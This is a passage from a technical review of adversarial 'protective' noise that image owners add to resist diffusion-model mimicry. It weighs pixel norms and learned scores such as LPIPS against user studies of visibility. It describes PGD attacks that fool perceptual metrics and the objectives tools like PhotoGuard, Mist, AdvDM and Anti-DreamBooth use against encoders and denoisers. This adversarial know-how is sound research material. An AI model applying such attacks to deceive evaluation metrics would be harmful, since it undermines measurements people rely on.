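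In the macaw image, the median participant noticed PGD noise when its root-mean-square size was about 2 levels. When every colour value was instead moved toward mid-grey by an equal amount, that amount had to reach 8.5 levels to be noticed, which made the ℓ2 norm of the change about four times as large. The ℓ∞ norm matched visibility no better. In the cat image, participants noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels at 35 levels, and a change to a square of 101 × 101 pixels at 12 levels.

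Sen and colleagues also found a difference that no ℓp norm captures. They altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either around the eyes or at scattered points. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size in any ℓp norm, but the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one only at 62. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels, but the same kind of change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The researchers suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal. Of all the norms they tried, p = 3 came closest to matching the participants, but its value still varied considerably from one kind of change to another.

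The threshold for PGD noise on the macaw is the most relevant to protection, because most protective tools use PGD. At a budget of 12/255, the ten tools that Park and colleagues compared made typical changes of about 4 to 6 levels, two to three times that threshold. Sen and colleagues' participants could switch back to the original with a key press, which makes a change easier to spot. They judged only three photographs, so thresholds for other pictures may be quite different.

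Sharif and colleagues asked what changes an ℓp ball can contain besides faint noise. They had 399 people label thumbnails of handwritten digits or of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Some participants saw originals, some saw images altered to fool a neural network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. For the digits, a member of the team made the versions meant to mislead people by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, the team made both altered sets with the same kind of algorithm, steering it toward high structural similarity to the original for the set meant to fool the network and low similarity for the set meant to mislead people too.

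| Limit on the change | Correct labels, originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, on average 4 to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 length of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These limits are large. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is 25.5/255, and at this resolution an ℓ2 length of 6 corresponds to a typical change of almost 28 levels. The results refute the idea that images at the same norm look equally similar to the original, but they provide little evidence about a budget of 4/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower limits. Labelling is also a crude test of visibility, because people notice noise long before it makes them mistake a cat for a dog. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution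 Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers some weaker evidence for smaller budgets. It reports that changes within 8/255 fairly often altered the class its authors saw in small photographs, but this was their own impression and they did no formal study.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) reports a more favourable result for one of the norms than its conclusion suggests. The researchers applied six attacks at five strengths each to twelve photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people rated them in a laboratory with controlled lighting, a fixed screen and a viewing distance of about seven picture heights. They saw each altered image beside the original and graded it from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The researchers then compared how various measures ranked the images with how the viewers ranked them,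 using a correlation where 1 means a perfect match.

The ℓ∞ norm scored 0.645, the worst of the eighteen measures. The ℓ2 norm scored 0.958, as did PSNR, which ranks pictures of equal size exactly as ℓ2 does. Only MAD, a measure designed to model human vision, scored higher, at 0.973. Fezza and colleagues conclude that ℓp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial changes are, but their rankings support this much more for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2.

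The good score for ℓ2 is consistent with the macaw experiment. Fezza and colleagues compared fairly similar kinds of noise, ranging from invisible to severe, whereas Sen and colleagues deliberately compared changes of very different shapes. The ℓ2 norm can therefore help to rank pictures that carry similar noise, but it doesn't give a threshold below which people see nothing. If a tool spreads its noise differently, its pictures may look better or worse than others with the same ℓ2 norm.

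### Visibility at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255

The most useful evidence for owners comes from experiments that tested particular budgets on photographs larger than thumbnails. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each image for a second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the two were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so only rates above that indicate that people saw a difference.

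Xu and colleagues tested protective noise itself. For each budget, they used three high-resolution photographs of each of ten people and paired every original with its protected version. Participants chose from three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on fooling AI models that interpret images, viewers sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images into "perturbed" and "clean". They knew that some had been changed but had no originals for comparison.

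| ℓ∞ budget | Pairs called different (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Correct answers, with 33% expected from guessing (Xu and colleagues) | Altered images flagged (*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | – | – |
| 4/255 | 11% | 35% | – |
| 8/255 | 39% | 61% | 27.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 88% | 42% |

The two experiments with originals agree fairly well. After correcting for guessing, both suggest that viewers saw the change in somewhat under half of the pairs at 8/255. Visibility rises steeply between 4/255 and 8/255, so a designer who uses a budget of 8/255 cannot rely on results obtained at 4/255.

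Xu and colleagues call the images at 4/255 visually indistinguishable. Their average score of 35% is at chance, but it would be the same if the noise were obvious in one pair out of forty and invisible in the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers reported a difference 11% of the time at the same budget, compared with 4.1% for identical pairs, which suggests that a few viewers did see something, at least in those photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues computed their noise against classifiers trained to resist it, so its texture may differ from that of protective noise.

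People flag fewer pictures when they can't see the original, as visitors to a portfolio can't. But the 27.4% and 42% are hard to interpret as detection rates because participants also mislabelled some clean images. A second experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images and only about 30% of those from each of two versions of M-Attack. Since the limit was the same for all four attacks, it cannot have determined how visible the noise was.

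Laidlaw and colleagues also tested changes that aren't additive noise. Participants answered "different" for 37% of pairs when small parts of the picture were warped at the strongest setting, about the same as for noise at 8/255, even though pixel norms give the two changes very different distances. For recolouring, which shifts similar colours together, they answered "different" for 42% of pairs at the medium setting and 75% at the strongest.

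There is less evidence on artworks. The rates from Laidlaw and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues are for photographs, which usually have plenty of texture. At the same budget, noise is likely to show more on a flat-colour illustration and less on a heavily brushed oil painting. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) included a survey whose instructions used an image at 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed one and an image at 1/255 to show that changes can be hard to spot. Such instructions give some idea of what researchers expect people to see.

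### Influence without noticing

A change can affect what people choose even if they would not report seeing it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and about 390 people in each main experiment.

Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the noise pushed a neural network toward "cat" on one copy and toward "truck" on the other. Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. At a budget of 2 levels, their choice matched the noise on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A neural network that had not been used to compute the noise made the matching choice on 85.3%. The human bias grew with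 the budget. It also appeared in an experiment where the second copy carried a mirror image of the same noise, which has the same norms, so the amount of noise alone cannot explain the bias.

An effect of two percentage points is too small to show in one person's answers, and it took hundreds of participants to establish. People also made few errors when asked to name what was in a single altered picture, even at 16 levels. For an owner, the effect is probably negligible, because viewers will still recognize what a protected picture shows. Still, noise that shifts people's choices must have reached their visual system, so even at 2/255 "imperceptible" is wrong if it means that the noise has no effect on viewers. Owners need the word in a narrower sense, that viewers under stated conditions cannot detect the change. An experiment has to test that directly, by asking people to tell altered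 pictures from clean ones.

Veerabadran and colleagues write that the ℓ∞ limit "does not prevent individuals from detecting changes to the image". Some newer work reflects this in its wording. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 and explicitly does not claim that any of them is imperceptible.

### How small a budget has to be

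Norms have practical advantages unrelated to human vision. A program can check an ℓ∞ limit with one subtraction and one comparison per colour value, and anyone who checks the same two files gets the same answer. The limit also applies to each individual picture, whereas a visibility rate from a user study is an average. Speed matters too, because search methods have to measure distance many times, as Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) point out in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. They built an alternative in which a person repeatedly picks the altered images that look closest to the original, and the program searches further from those. In their experiments this took only around ten questions per image, which is workable for a few pictures but tedious for a whole portfolio.

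In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends norms as convenient to implement and to study mathematically, but notes that some suit the purpose better than others. In one example, a handwritten digit is closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. Like the 2014 experiments on digits, this example supports using ℓ∞ to keep the content legible, but it doesn't show that ℓ∞ hides the noise.

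A designer who also wants the norm to support a claim of invisibility needs a much smaller budget than most tools use. For ordinary photographs, 2/255 is the safest of the budgets tested. At that budget, people called 7% of pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. At 4/255 the claim is defensible for the portraits that Xu and colleagues tested and less certain for other photographs. At 8/255 it fails in both experiments that let people compare the altered image with the original.

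Even a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit file can record, does not guarantee that a perturbation will be invisible in every picture. Raising a value from 128 to 129 increases the light emitted by about 1.7%. On a good screen, a step that small can be just visible where two large flat areas meet, as in the bands that sometimes appear in digital skies. Fine noise of one level is much harder to see than such a step, but an ℓ∞ limit allows both.

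Of the ℓ∞ budgets compared earlier, only those of the Mist variant, ACE and HAAD fall in the range where viewers rarely detect noise in photographs. Designers who use larger budgets need to run a user study on their noise before calling it imperceptible.

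## Whether learned similarity scores can support a claim of invisibility

User studies take time and money, so many papers on protective noise report a similarity score instead. The best known is LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two pictures. Glaze uses LPIPS to limit the noise it adds, and Park and colleagues use it to compare how visible the noise from different tools is. LPIPS matches human judgments better than pixel norms do. But its developers fitted it to people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original, and those judgments don't show at what score a change becomes visible.

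### How SSIM and LPIPS work

SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004 and needs no neural network. It compares small windows at the same place in both pictures by their brightness, contrast and pattern. In its usual form, the score for windows a and b is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

where μ is the mean of a window's values, σ² their variance and σ_ab the covariance of the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. A picture's score is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1.

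Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM partly accounts for the way texture hides noise. In a nearly flat window, where pixel values vary by about 2 levels, random noise with a typical size of 4 levels lowers the score to about 0.81 with the usual constants. In a textured window, where values vary by about 30 levels, the same noise lowers it only to 0.99.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a metric for comparing x with x′.

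1. Feed both pictures to a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, and record the output of several layers. Layer l produces a grid of Hₗ × Wₗ positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1. Call the results f for x and f′ for x′.
3. Subtract one list from the other and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
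4. Square the results, add them up at each position, average over the positions in a layer and sum over the layers.

In symbols,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/(HₗWₗ)) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ − f′ₗ)‖₂²

where the inner sum runs over positions, wₗ holds the channel weights of layer l, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Identical pictures score 0.

Zhang and colleagues found that the features of ordinary classification networks already matched human judgements much better than SSIM did, and that fitting the weights improved the match only slightly. Networks trained without human labels also did well, but untrained ones did much worse. The researchers suggest that features which help a network predict what is in a picture also reflect what people find similar.

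### What the judges answered

The human judgements come from BAPPS, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected on Mechanical Turk. It contains about 484,000 judgements of patches 64 pixels wide. In the main task, participants saw an original patch and two damaged copies, and took about three seconds on average to choose the copy closer to the original. The damage included blur, random noise, colour shifts, warping, JPEG compression and the output of image-processing networks, but not noise computed to mislead a model.

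To fit the weights, the developers computed the LPIPS distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two copies. A small extra network, g, predicted from these distances which copy people would choose, and training adjusted w and g together to improve the prediction. This rewards putting the copies in the right order. If every LPIPS value doubled, g could compensate and still predict the same choices, so the fitting doesn't tie any particular value to a meaning such as "just visible".

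The difference matters most when both copies fall on the same side of the threshold. A judge may have to choose between two badly blurred copies, or between two that look untouched. A score can order every such pair correctly without indicating where the threshold lies.

LPIPS is clearly better than the older measures at ordering copies by their similarity to the original. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) selected 12,227 BAPPS cases in which all five judges had chosen the same copy. LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with the judges in 92.4% of these cases, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for the ℓ2 norm.

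Zhang and colleagues also ran a task closer to what an image owner needs, in which participants said whether an original patch and an altered one were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues later adopted this quick procedure. Zhang's team added the task because it has a correct answer, whereas people asked which copy is "closer" can decide for themselves which kind of similarity counts. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) likewise describes the same-or-different data as more objective.

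Even so, researchers usually use these data to test the order of the scores. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which ranks the pairs from most to least similar and checks whether those that people called "the same" come first. Suppose people detect the change in three pairs 5%, 40% and 90% of the time. One score gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both scores rank the pairs correctly, but a limit of 0.4 would admit all three pairs under the first score and none under the second. Each pair in the data also has only three judgements, far too few to estimate how often people detect that change.

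LPIPS isn't always the best metric, even for ranking. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports that on one of the two distortion types in these data, a method that uses no training data scored 55.9% on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 46.9% for LPIPS.

### How well LPIPS tracked detection

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with results from their own study, in which participants judged whether two images were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of change at three strengths each. Across these 21 combinations, the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet features, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. The ℓ2 norm did worse than even the features of an untrained network.

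This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the average visibility of quite different changes. It is much weaker evidence about a single picture, because each of the 21 points averages about 130 pairs. An illustrator's very smooth image, for example, may be an exception.

Two of the seven kinds of change used LPIPS itself as the limit. One, PPGD, is a version of PGD that returns to an LPIPS ball instead of an ℓp ball. The other, LPA, adds a penalty whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit. Participants called these shares of the pairs different:

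| LPIPS limit | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 45% |

If we correct these shares for false alarms on identical pairs, participants saw the change in about 5% of the PPGD pairs and 24% of the LPA pairs at a limit of 0.5. Some of the gap may arise because LPA's pictures were closer to the limit. Still, a designer who knows only the limit cannot tell which rate to expect.

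*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites this study for the rule that people can see a difference when LPIPS exceeds 0.5. The table shows no such threshold, since participants called most pairs the same even at a limit of 1.0. The number also doesn't transfer between versions of the score, because Laidlaw and colleagues left out the learned weights and took the square root of the summed differences, while the formula in *R-LPIPS* has weights and no root.

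The same study gives a reason to use LPIPS as a limit. PPGD with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 was about as visible as ℓ∞ noise at 4/255, but it made the classifier fail on 68.6% of pictures, compared with 44.3% for the ℓ∞ noise. Each attack was tested on a classifier trained to resist it. An LPIPS limit can therefore help a tool put noise where people notice it less, but it cannot guarantee that the noise is invisible.

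### Small perturbations that overturn the scores

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so the methods that fool classifiers can also be used to attack it. Ghildyal and Liu took the cases where all judges agreed and added noise to the copy the judges had found closer. They counted an attack as successful if it reversed the score's ranking of the two copies. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 3.8 of the 255 levels. A second attack changed a single pixel. The last two columns of the table include only cases where the score had agreed with the judges before the attack.

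| Score | Agreement before attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The PGD results are more convincing. Against LPIPS with AlexNet, successful noise had a typical size of only 1.3 levels, and it lay on patches that were already visibly damaged. Ghildyal and Liu inspected the noise themselves and judged it invisible, which seems plausible at that size. They also considered the one-pixel changes imperceptible, but a single bright dot can stand out in a patch 64 pixels wide.

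DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) was the most robust of the learned scores against PGD. It smooths features, then compares summary measures over whole feature maps instead of matching features position by position, so it can tolerate blades of grass that have moved slightly. This tolerance makes sense for rating compressed photographs, but a viewer who switches between the two versions of an image may still see the grass move.

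Checking with a second score reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ghildyal and Liu warped image patches until LPIPS with AlexNet reversed its similarity ranking, and kept the 2,726 whose changes they could not see. They then added 20 steps of PGD noise, again computed on AlexNet. The combined change reversed 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those by DISTS, and 33% of those by E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the pictures. It reversed only 13% for ST-LPIPS with AlexNet, a version designed to tolerate small shifts.

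DreamSim, a newer score, has the same weakness. It joins the features of three large image models, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into one vector for each picture and computes

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. Its developers tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two variations was more similar to a reference picture. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, used PGD to increase the DreamSim distance between a picture and a copy that looked the same. The result was as large as the distance between pictures of plainly different things.

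All these attacks raise the distance score while barely changing how the picture looks, so a high score does not always mean a visible change. The opposite error, a low score for noise that people can see, is worse for an image's owner, but these experiments did not look for it.

### Why a more robust score can be the wrong one

Researchers have built versions of the scores that resist such attacks. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues made R-LPIPS by refitting the LPIPS weights while an attacker perturbed one of the damaged copies at every training step. On clean data, R-LPIPS agreed with people almost as often as ordinary LPIPS did. On damage produced by neural networks, noise of 8/255 lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 74.8%.

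This kind of training assumes that people cannot see noise within the chosen ℓp ball. In their main demonstration, the researchers used noise with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which they call nearly imperceptible, to push ordinary LPIPS above 0.5 on almost every photograph. R-LPIPS stayed low, which they count as correct. But 0.05 is 12.75/255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed the difference in 39% of pairs at a smaller budget of 8/255. The high LPIPS value may therefore have been more accurate for many of these photographs. Designers of protective noise should be wary of a score trained to ignore the kind of noise their tool adds.

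LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the features never move further than the picture does in ℓ2 distance. If the feature vectors also have length 1, then for any pictures x₁ and x₂,

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Setting x₂ = x₁ gives d(x₁ + δ, x₁) ≤ ‖δ‖₂, so a small perturbation always gets a small score. But this bound is vacuous at the perturbation sizes protective tools use. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 RGB image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12, while d can never exceed 2. The bound also doesn't show that a small score means an invisible change, which is what an image's owner would need to know.

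### LPIPS as a limit on the search

A score can be accurate for ordinary noise and still fail when a tool optimizes noise against it. Under an LPIPS limit, optimization favours the changes that disrupt the generator most per unit of LPIPS, including some that people see but that barely affect the network features. One likely cause is that LPIPS divides each position's features by their length, so it responds only weakly to changes that scale all the features there together, as a local loss of contrast roughly does. The higher detection rates for LPA are consistent with this problem, because LPA was also the stronger attack at each limit.

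Glaze adds a further difficulty, because it treats its LPIPS budget p as a penalty. It minimizes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

where Φ extracts the picture's features and x_T is the same artwork redrawn in another style. The penalty is zero up to p and then grows in proportion to the excess. Suppose α is 10 and the picture has just reached the limit. Another 0.01 of LPIPS costs 0.1. If it brings the features closer by 0.2, the total still falls, and the search continues past p. A large enough α would prevent this, but how large it has to be depends on the picture. With a fixed α, the formula discourages overshooting without ruling it out.

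Laidlaw and colleagues had the same problem with LPA. They start with a weak penalty and repeat the search up to five times, making the penalty ten times stronger whenever the result lies outside the limit. If the final result is still outside, they move it back within the limit. One method they tried scales δ by a factor between 0 and 1, using ten steps of bisection to find a factor that meets the limit. They also made a faster version without this correction, which they consider unsuitable for evaluation because its images may exceed the limit. A protective tool could add the same correction at the end and then check the saved file. This would enforce a limit on LPIPS, but not on visibility.

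### When the scores disagree

Published results often depend on which score is used. At a budget of 12/255, Park and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.226 for PhotoGuard's noise on faces and 0.115 on paintings. The PSNR was almost the same for both, at 34.6 and 34.3 dB. Brushwork may hide the noise better than skin does, in which case LPIPS reflects a visible difference that PSNR misses. Or LPIPS may respond less to noise in paintings because its features come from a network trained on photographs. Only a test with viewers could separate these explanations.

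The ranking of the tools also depends on the metric. On paintings, AdvDM has a better PSNR than PhotoGuard (34.8 against 34.3 dB) but a worse LPIPS (0.137 against 0.115). On faces, AdvDM is slightly better by both metrics. Park and colleagues describe a weakened version of their own tool as the second least visible on faces according to LPIPS, but it ranks fourth by PSNR.

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods with four measures. Besides PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, they used CIEDE2000, a formula for colour difference. FSGM is a variant of Anti-DreamBooth, and SimAC is a method that takes the frequencies in a picture into account. On face photographs, these methods changed the picture least:

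| ℓ∞ budget | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | MetaCloak | MetaCloak | MetaCloak | MetaCloak |
| 16/255 | FSGM | FSGM | SimAC | FSGM |
| Average over budgets | AdvDM | MetaCloak | SimAC | MetaCloak |

At 4/255, where the choice of measure matters least, the same method scores best on all four measures. At 16/255, one method scores best on LPIPS and another on the other three. Ye and colleagues conclude that SimAC excels in perceptual stealth at low budgets, but in their results at 4/255 it ranks sixth of eight methods on LPIPS.

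Of the four, only CIEDE2000 has a unit tied to what people can just see. By convention, a difference of about 1 is just noticeable between two plain patches of colour side by side. Ye and colleagues combine the differences at all pixels into one ℓ2 length. For a picture 512 pixels wide, dividing that length by 512 gives a typical value per pixel, which is about 1.7 for MetaCloak at 4/255 and 6.7 for FSGM at 16/255. Neither number gives a detection rate, because people see fine noise less easily than a difference between plain patches.

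Comparing LPIPS values across papers is even riskier. The LPIPS package includes versions based on AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, and its maintainers ask researchers on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, to specify which one they used. Neither Park and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues do so. The choice can change the values considerably. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, distances computed with AlexNet were about twice as large as those computed with ResNet-50, another classification network.

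Image size also affects LPIPS. Halving a picture's width and height averages each block of four pixels into one. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, this halves its typical amplitude. Shrinking the pictures before computing the score can therefore lower the LPIPS reported for the same published files.

Published LPIPS scores for PhotoGuard, for example, are hard to reconcile. Ye and colleagues report 0.068 on faces at 4/255 and 0.433 at 16/255. Linear interpolation between these values gives about 0.31 at 12/255, well above the 0.226 that Park and colleagues measured on pictures of the same size. The two groups used different photographs and may have used different LPIPS networks, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the noise itself.

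### What a test of invisibility needs

To support the word "imperceptible", designers have to ask people to find the noise. A forced-choice test does this well. The viewer sees a protected and a clean version of a picture in random order and has to say which is protected. Viewers who are unsure have to guess, and guesses are right half the time. In a same-or-different test, a cautious viewer can instead answer "same" whenever in doubt, which makes the noise look less visible than it is.

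If viewers really see the noise in a share q of the trials and guess in the rest, the share of correct answers is

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2

so 60% correct means that they saw it in about a fifth of the trials. A score near 50% is convincing only if the test is large. With 100 independent trials and exactly half the answers correct, the data still allow a q of up to about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Answers from the same person or about the same picture are not fully independent, so a real test needs more.

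Designers should report results for each picture as well as the average, because an average can hide a single picture with an obvious perturbation. The test set should include the images owners publish, especially skin, clear skies, pencil sketches and flat-colour illustrations, which have little texture to mask the noise. Viewers should see the saved files, made with the tool's default settings.

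Designers who claim that protective noise is invisible should state the viewing conditions, including the screen's resolution and brightness, the viewing distance, the time allowed and whether viewers could zoom in. Zhang et al. and Laidlaw et al. recruited participants online and could not control their screens. Designers should also say who the viewers were, because illustrators who retouch pictures every day may notice more than the general public.

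Designers need two tests because owners have the original picture and visitors to a portfolio don't. The strict test shows viewers the protected picture beside its original. The other can show them two different pictures, one protected and one clean, and ask which is protected. Each picture should appear protected for half the viewers and clean for the other half, so that people who suspect all grainy pictures gain no advantage.

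Owners can see noise clearly and still accept it, so asking whether they would accept it doesn't establish that it is invisible. In a survey by Glaze's developers, over 92% of the 1,156 artists found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. This is useful to know before releasing a tool, but it measures acceptance rather than visibility.

LPIPS becomes more useful once a tool has passed a forced-choice test. The tool's designers can compare each tested picture's score with how often viewers found the noise, and use the score to flag new pictures that need a closer look. This relation between score and detection holds only for similar pictures and the same kind of noise. If a later version of the tool optimizes its noise against LPIPS, the designers have to repeat the viewer test.

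## How bounded noise disrupts a generative model

Most protective tools use PGD and differ mainly in the objective they optimize. Some objectives corrupt the compressed version of the picture, and others make the denoiser's predictions worse. The choice matters a great deal. When Park and colleagues gave older tools the same budget of 12/255, one cut a personalized model's likeness to the person by about two thirds, and another did not reduce it.

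### Attacking the encoder

The encoder is the first network that processes a published picture, and it is the cheapest to attack. PhotoGuard's encoder attack takes a target image y, such as a plain grey one, and solves

minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖₂²

If the search succeeds, people still see the photograph, but its latent resembles that of a grey square. An editor that starts from this latent receives little information about the original. The attack needs no prompt and doesn't involve the denoiser.

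PhotoGuard also has a more thorough version that runs the whole editor f and pulls its output toward the target y by minimizing ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₂². Computing the full gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes so much memory that, as Peng and colleagues note, PhotoGuard backpropagates through only a few.

Mist uses a repeating pattern with high contrast and sharp edges as its target, and adds the denoiser's training loss L to the objective:

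maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(x + δ) − λ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖₂²

The weight λ balances the two parts. The additions made almost no difference in Park and colleagues' test on faces, where Mist scored 0.152 and PhotoGuard 0.151, compared with 0.443 without protection. The score is the share of generated pictures that contain a detectable face multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the real person, so lower means better protection.

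Glaze computes a separate target for each artwork. Shan and colleagues argue that a fixed target wastes the perturbation budget on changing objects and layout, when an artist only needs the model to get the style wrong. Glaze ranks candidate styles by how far their average features are from the artist's and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Stable Diffusion then redraws the artwork in that style to produce the target. Since the original and the redrawn copy show the same scene, they differ mostly in style.

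Shan and colleagues conclude that PhotoGuard, which doesn't single out style, cannot prevent mimicry, but Park and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. On paintings, PhotoGuard lowered a score for similarity to the artist's style from 0.379 to 0.254, more than any other older tool they tested did. They did not test Glaze, so its focus on style may still make it more effective.

### Attacking the denoiser

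AdvDM uses the same loss as personalization but in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and AdvDM adjusts the picture to raise it:

maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: 𝔼 ‖n̂(zₜ, t, c) − n‖₂²

Here zₜ is the latent E(x + δ) mixed with random noise n. Each round of PGD draws a new step t and new noise, so the perturbation has to work on average across steps and noise samples. Fine-tuning lowers this same loss, and a high initial loss gives training more to correct. This weakens the rationale for the attack, which is that a model that cannot predict the noise on a picture cannot learn from that picture either. The owner also computes the perturbation against the original weights, which change as soon as training begins.

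Anti-DreamBooth takes this change into account. It wants the finished model to do badly on the clean photographs, although that model depends on the noise:

maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(θ*; x), where θ* minimizes L(θ; x + δ)

An exact solution would require a complete fine-tuning run for every step of PGD. The tool instead trains the surrogate briefly on the protected pictures, updates the noise against the new weights, and repeats. HAAD, by Xu and colleagues, works similarly but trains only the middle block of the denoiser, whose features describe content more than fine detail. A variant trains about 0.05% as many weights, limited to the parts of that block's cross-attention layers that respond most to personalization. Xu and colleagues report that this variant protects even better.

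In Park and colleagues' comparison on faces, Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.311 and AdvDM scored 0.345. Anti-DreamBooth did slightly better because it follows the surrogate model through training, but both tools did much worse than PhotoGuard, which does not use the denoiser.

A method called SDS raises further doubts about whether a high loss protects a picture. It saves computation by leaving the denoiser's derivative out of the gradient, and one version lowers the loss instead of raising it. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, describe this version as even more effective, though in their editing test it did less damage than the version that raises the loss. In Park and colleagues' test, the loss-lowering version gave no protection on faces, with a score of 0.498. On paintings it beat AdvDM, with a style similarity of 0.293 against 0.359. If lowering the loss can sometimes protect a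 picture better than raising it, the size of the loss cannot be the main cause of the damage.

### Pushing every error in the same direction

The difference between the predicted and the true noise is called the residual, r = n̂ − n. The training loss is its squared length, ‖r‖₂², and the gradient that updates the weights θ is

∇L = 2Gᵀr

where G contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. What the model learns from a picture therefore depends on the direction of the residual as well as its length.

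Suppose protective noise adds the same error b to the model's predictions for every picture in the misuser's training set. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by teaching the model to subtract b. The model still subtracts b when the misuser generates new images from random latents. Those latents contain no protective noise, so the subtraction introduces an error that leaves a pattern in the image.

If the errors differ from picture to picture, the corrections partly cancel. The average of k unrelated errors of length 1 is about 1/√k long, which is 0.5 for four photographs and 0.22 for twenty. If the errors share a direction, their average still has length 1. A misuser who collects more protected photographs therefore dilutes unrelated errors but not shared ones.

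ACE uses a shared direction. It picks one target image with latent T and, for every picture, solves

minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: 𝔼 ‖n̂(zₜ, t, c) − T‖₂²

Since n̂ = r + n, this pulls the residual toward T − n, which averages out to T over many draws of noise.

Park and colleagues replace T with rₜ, the average residual that the surrogate produces on the target image. They then split the squared distance into its parts:

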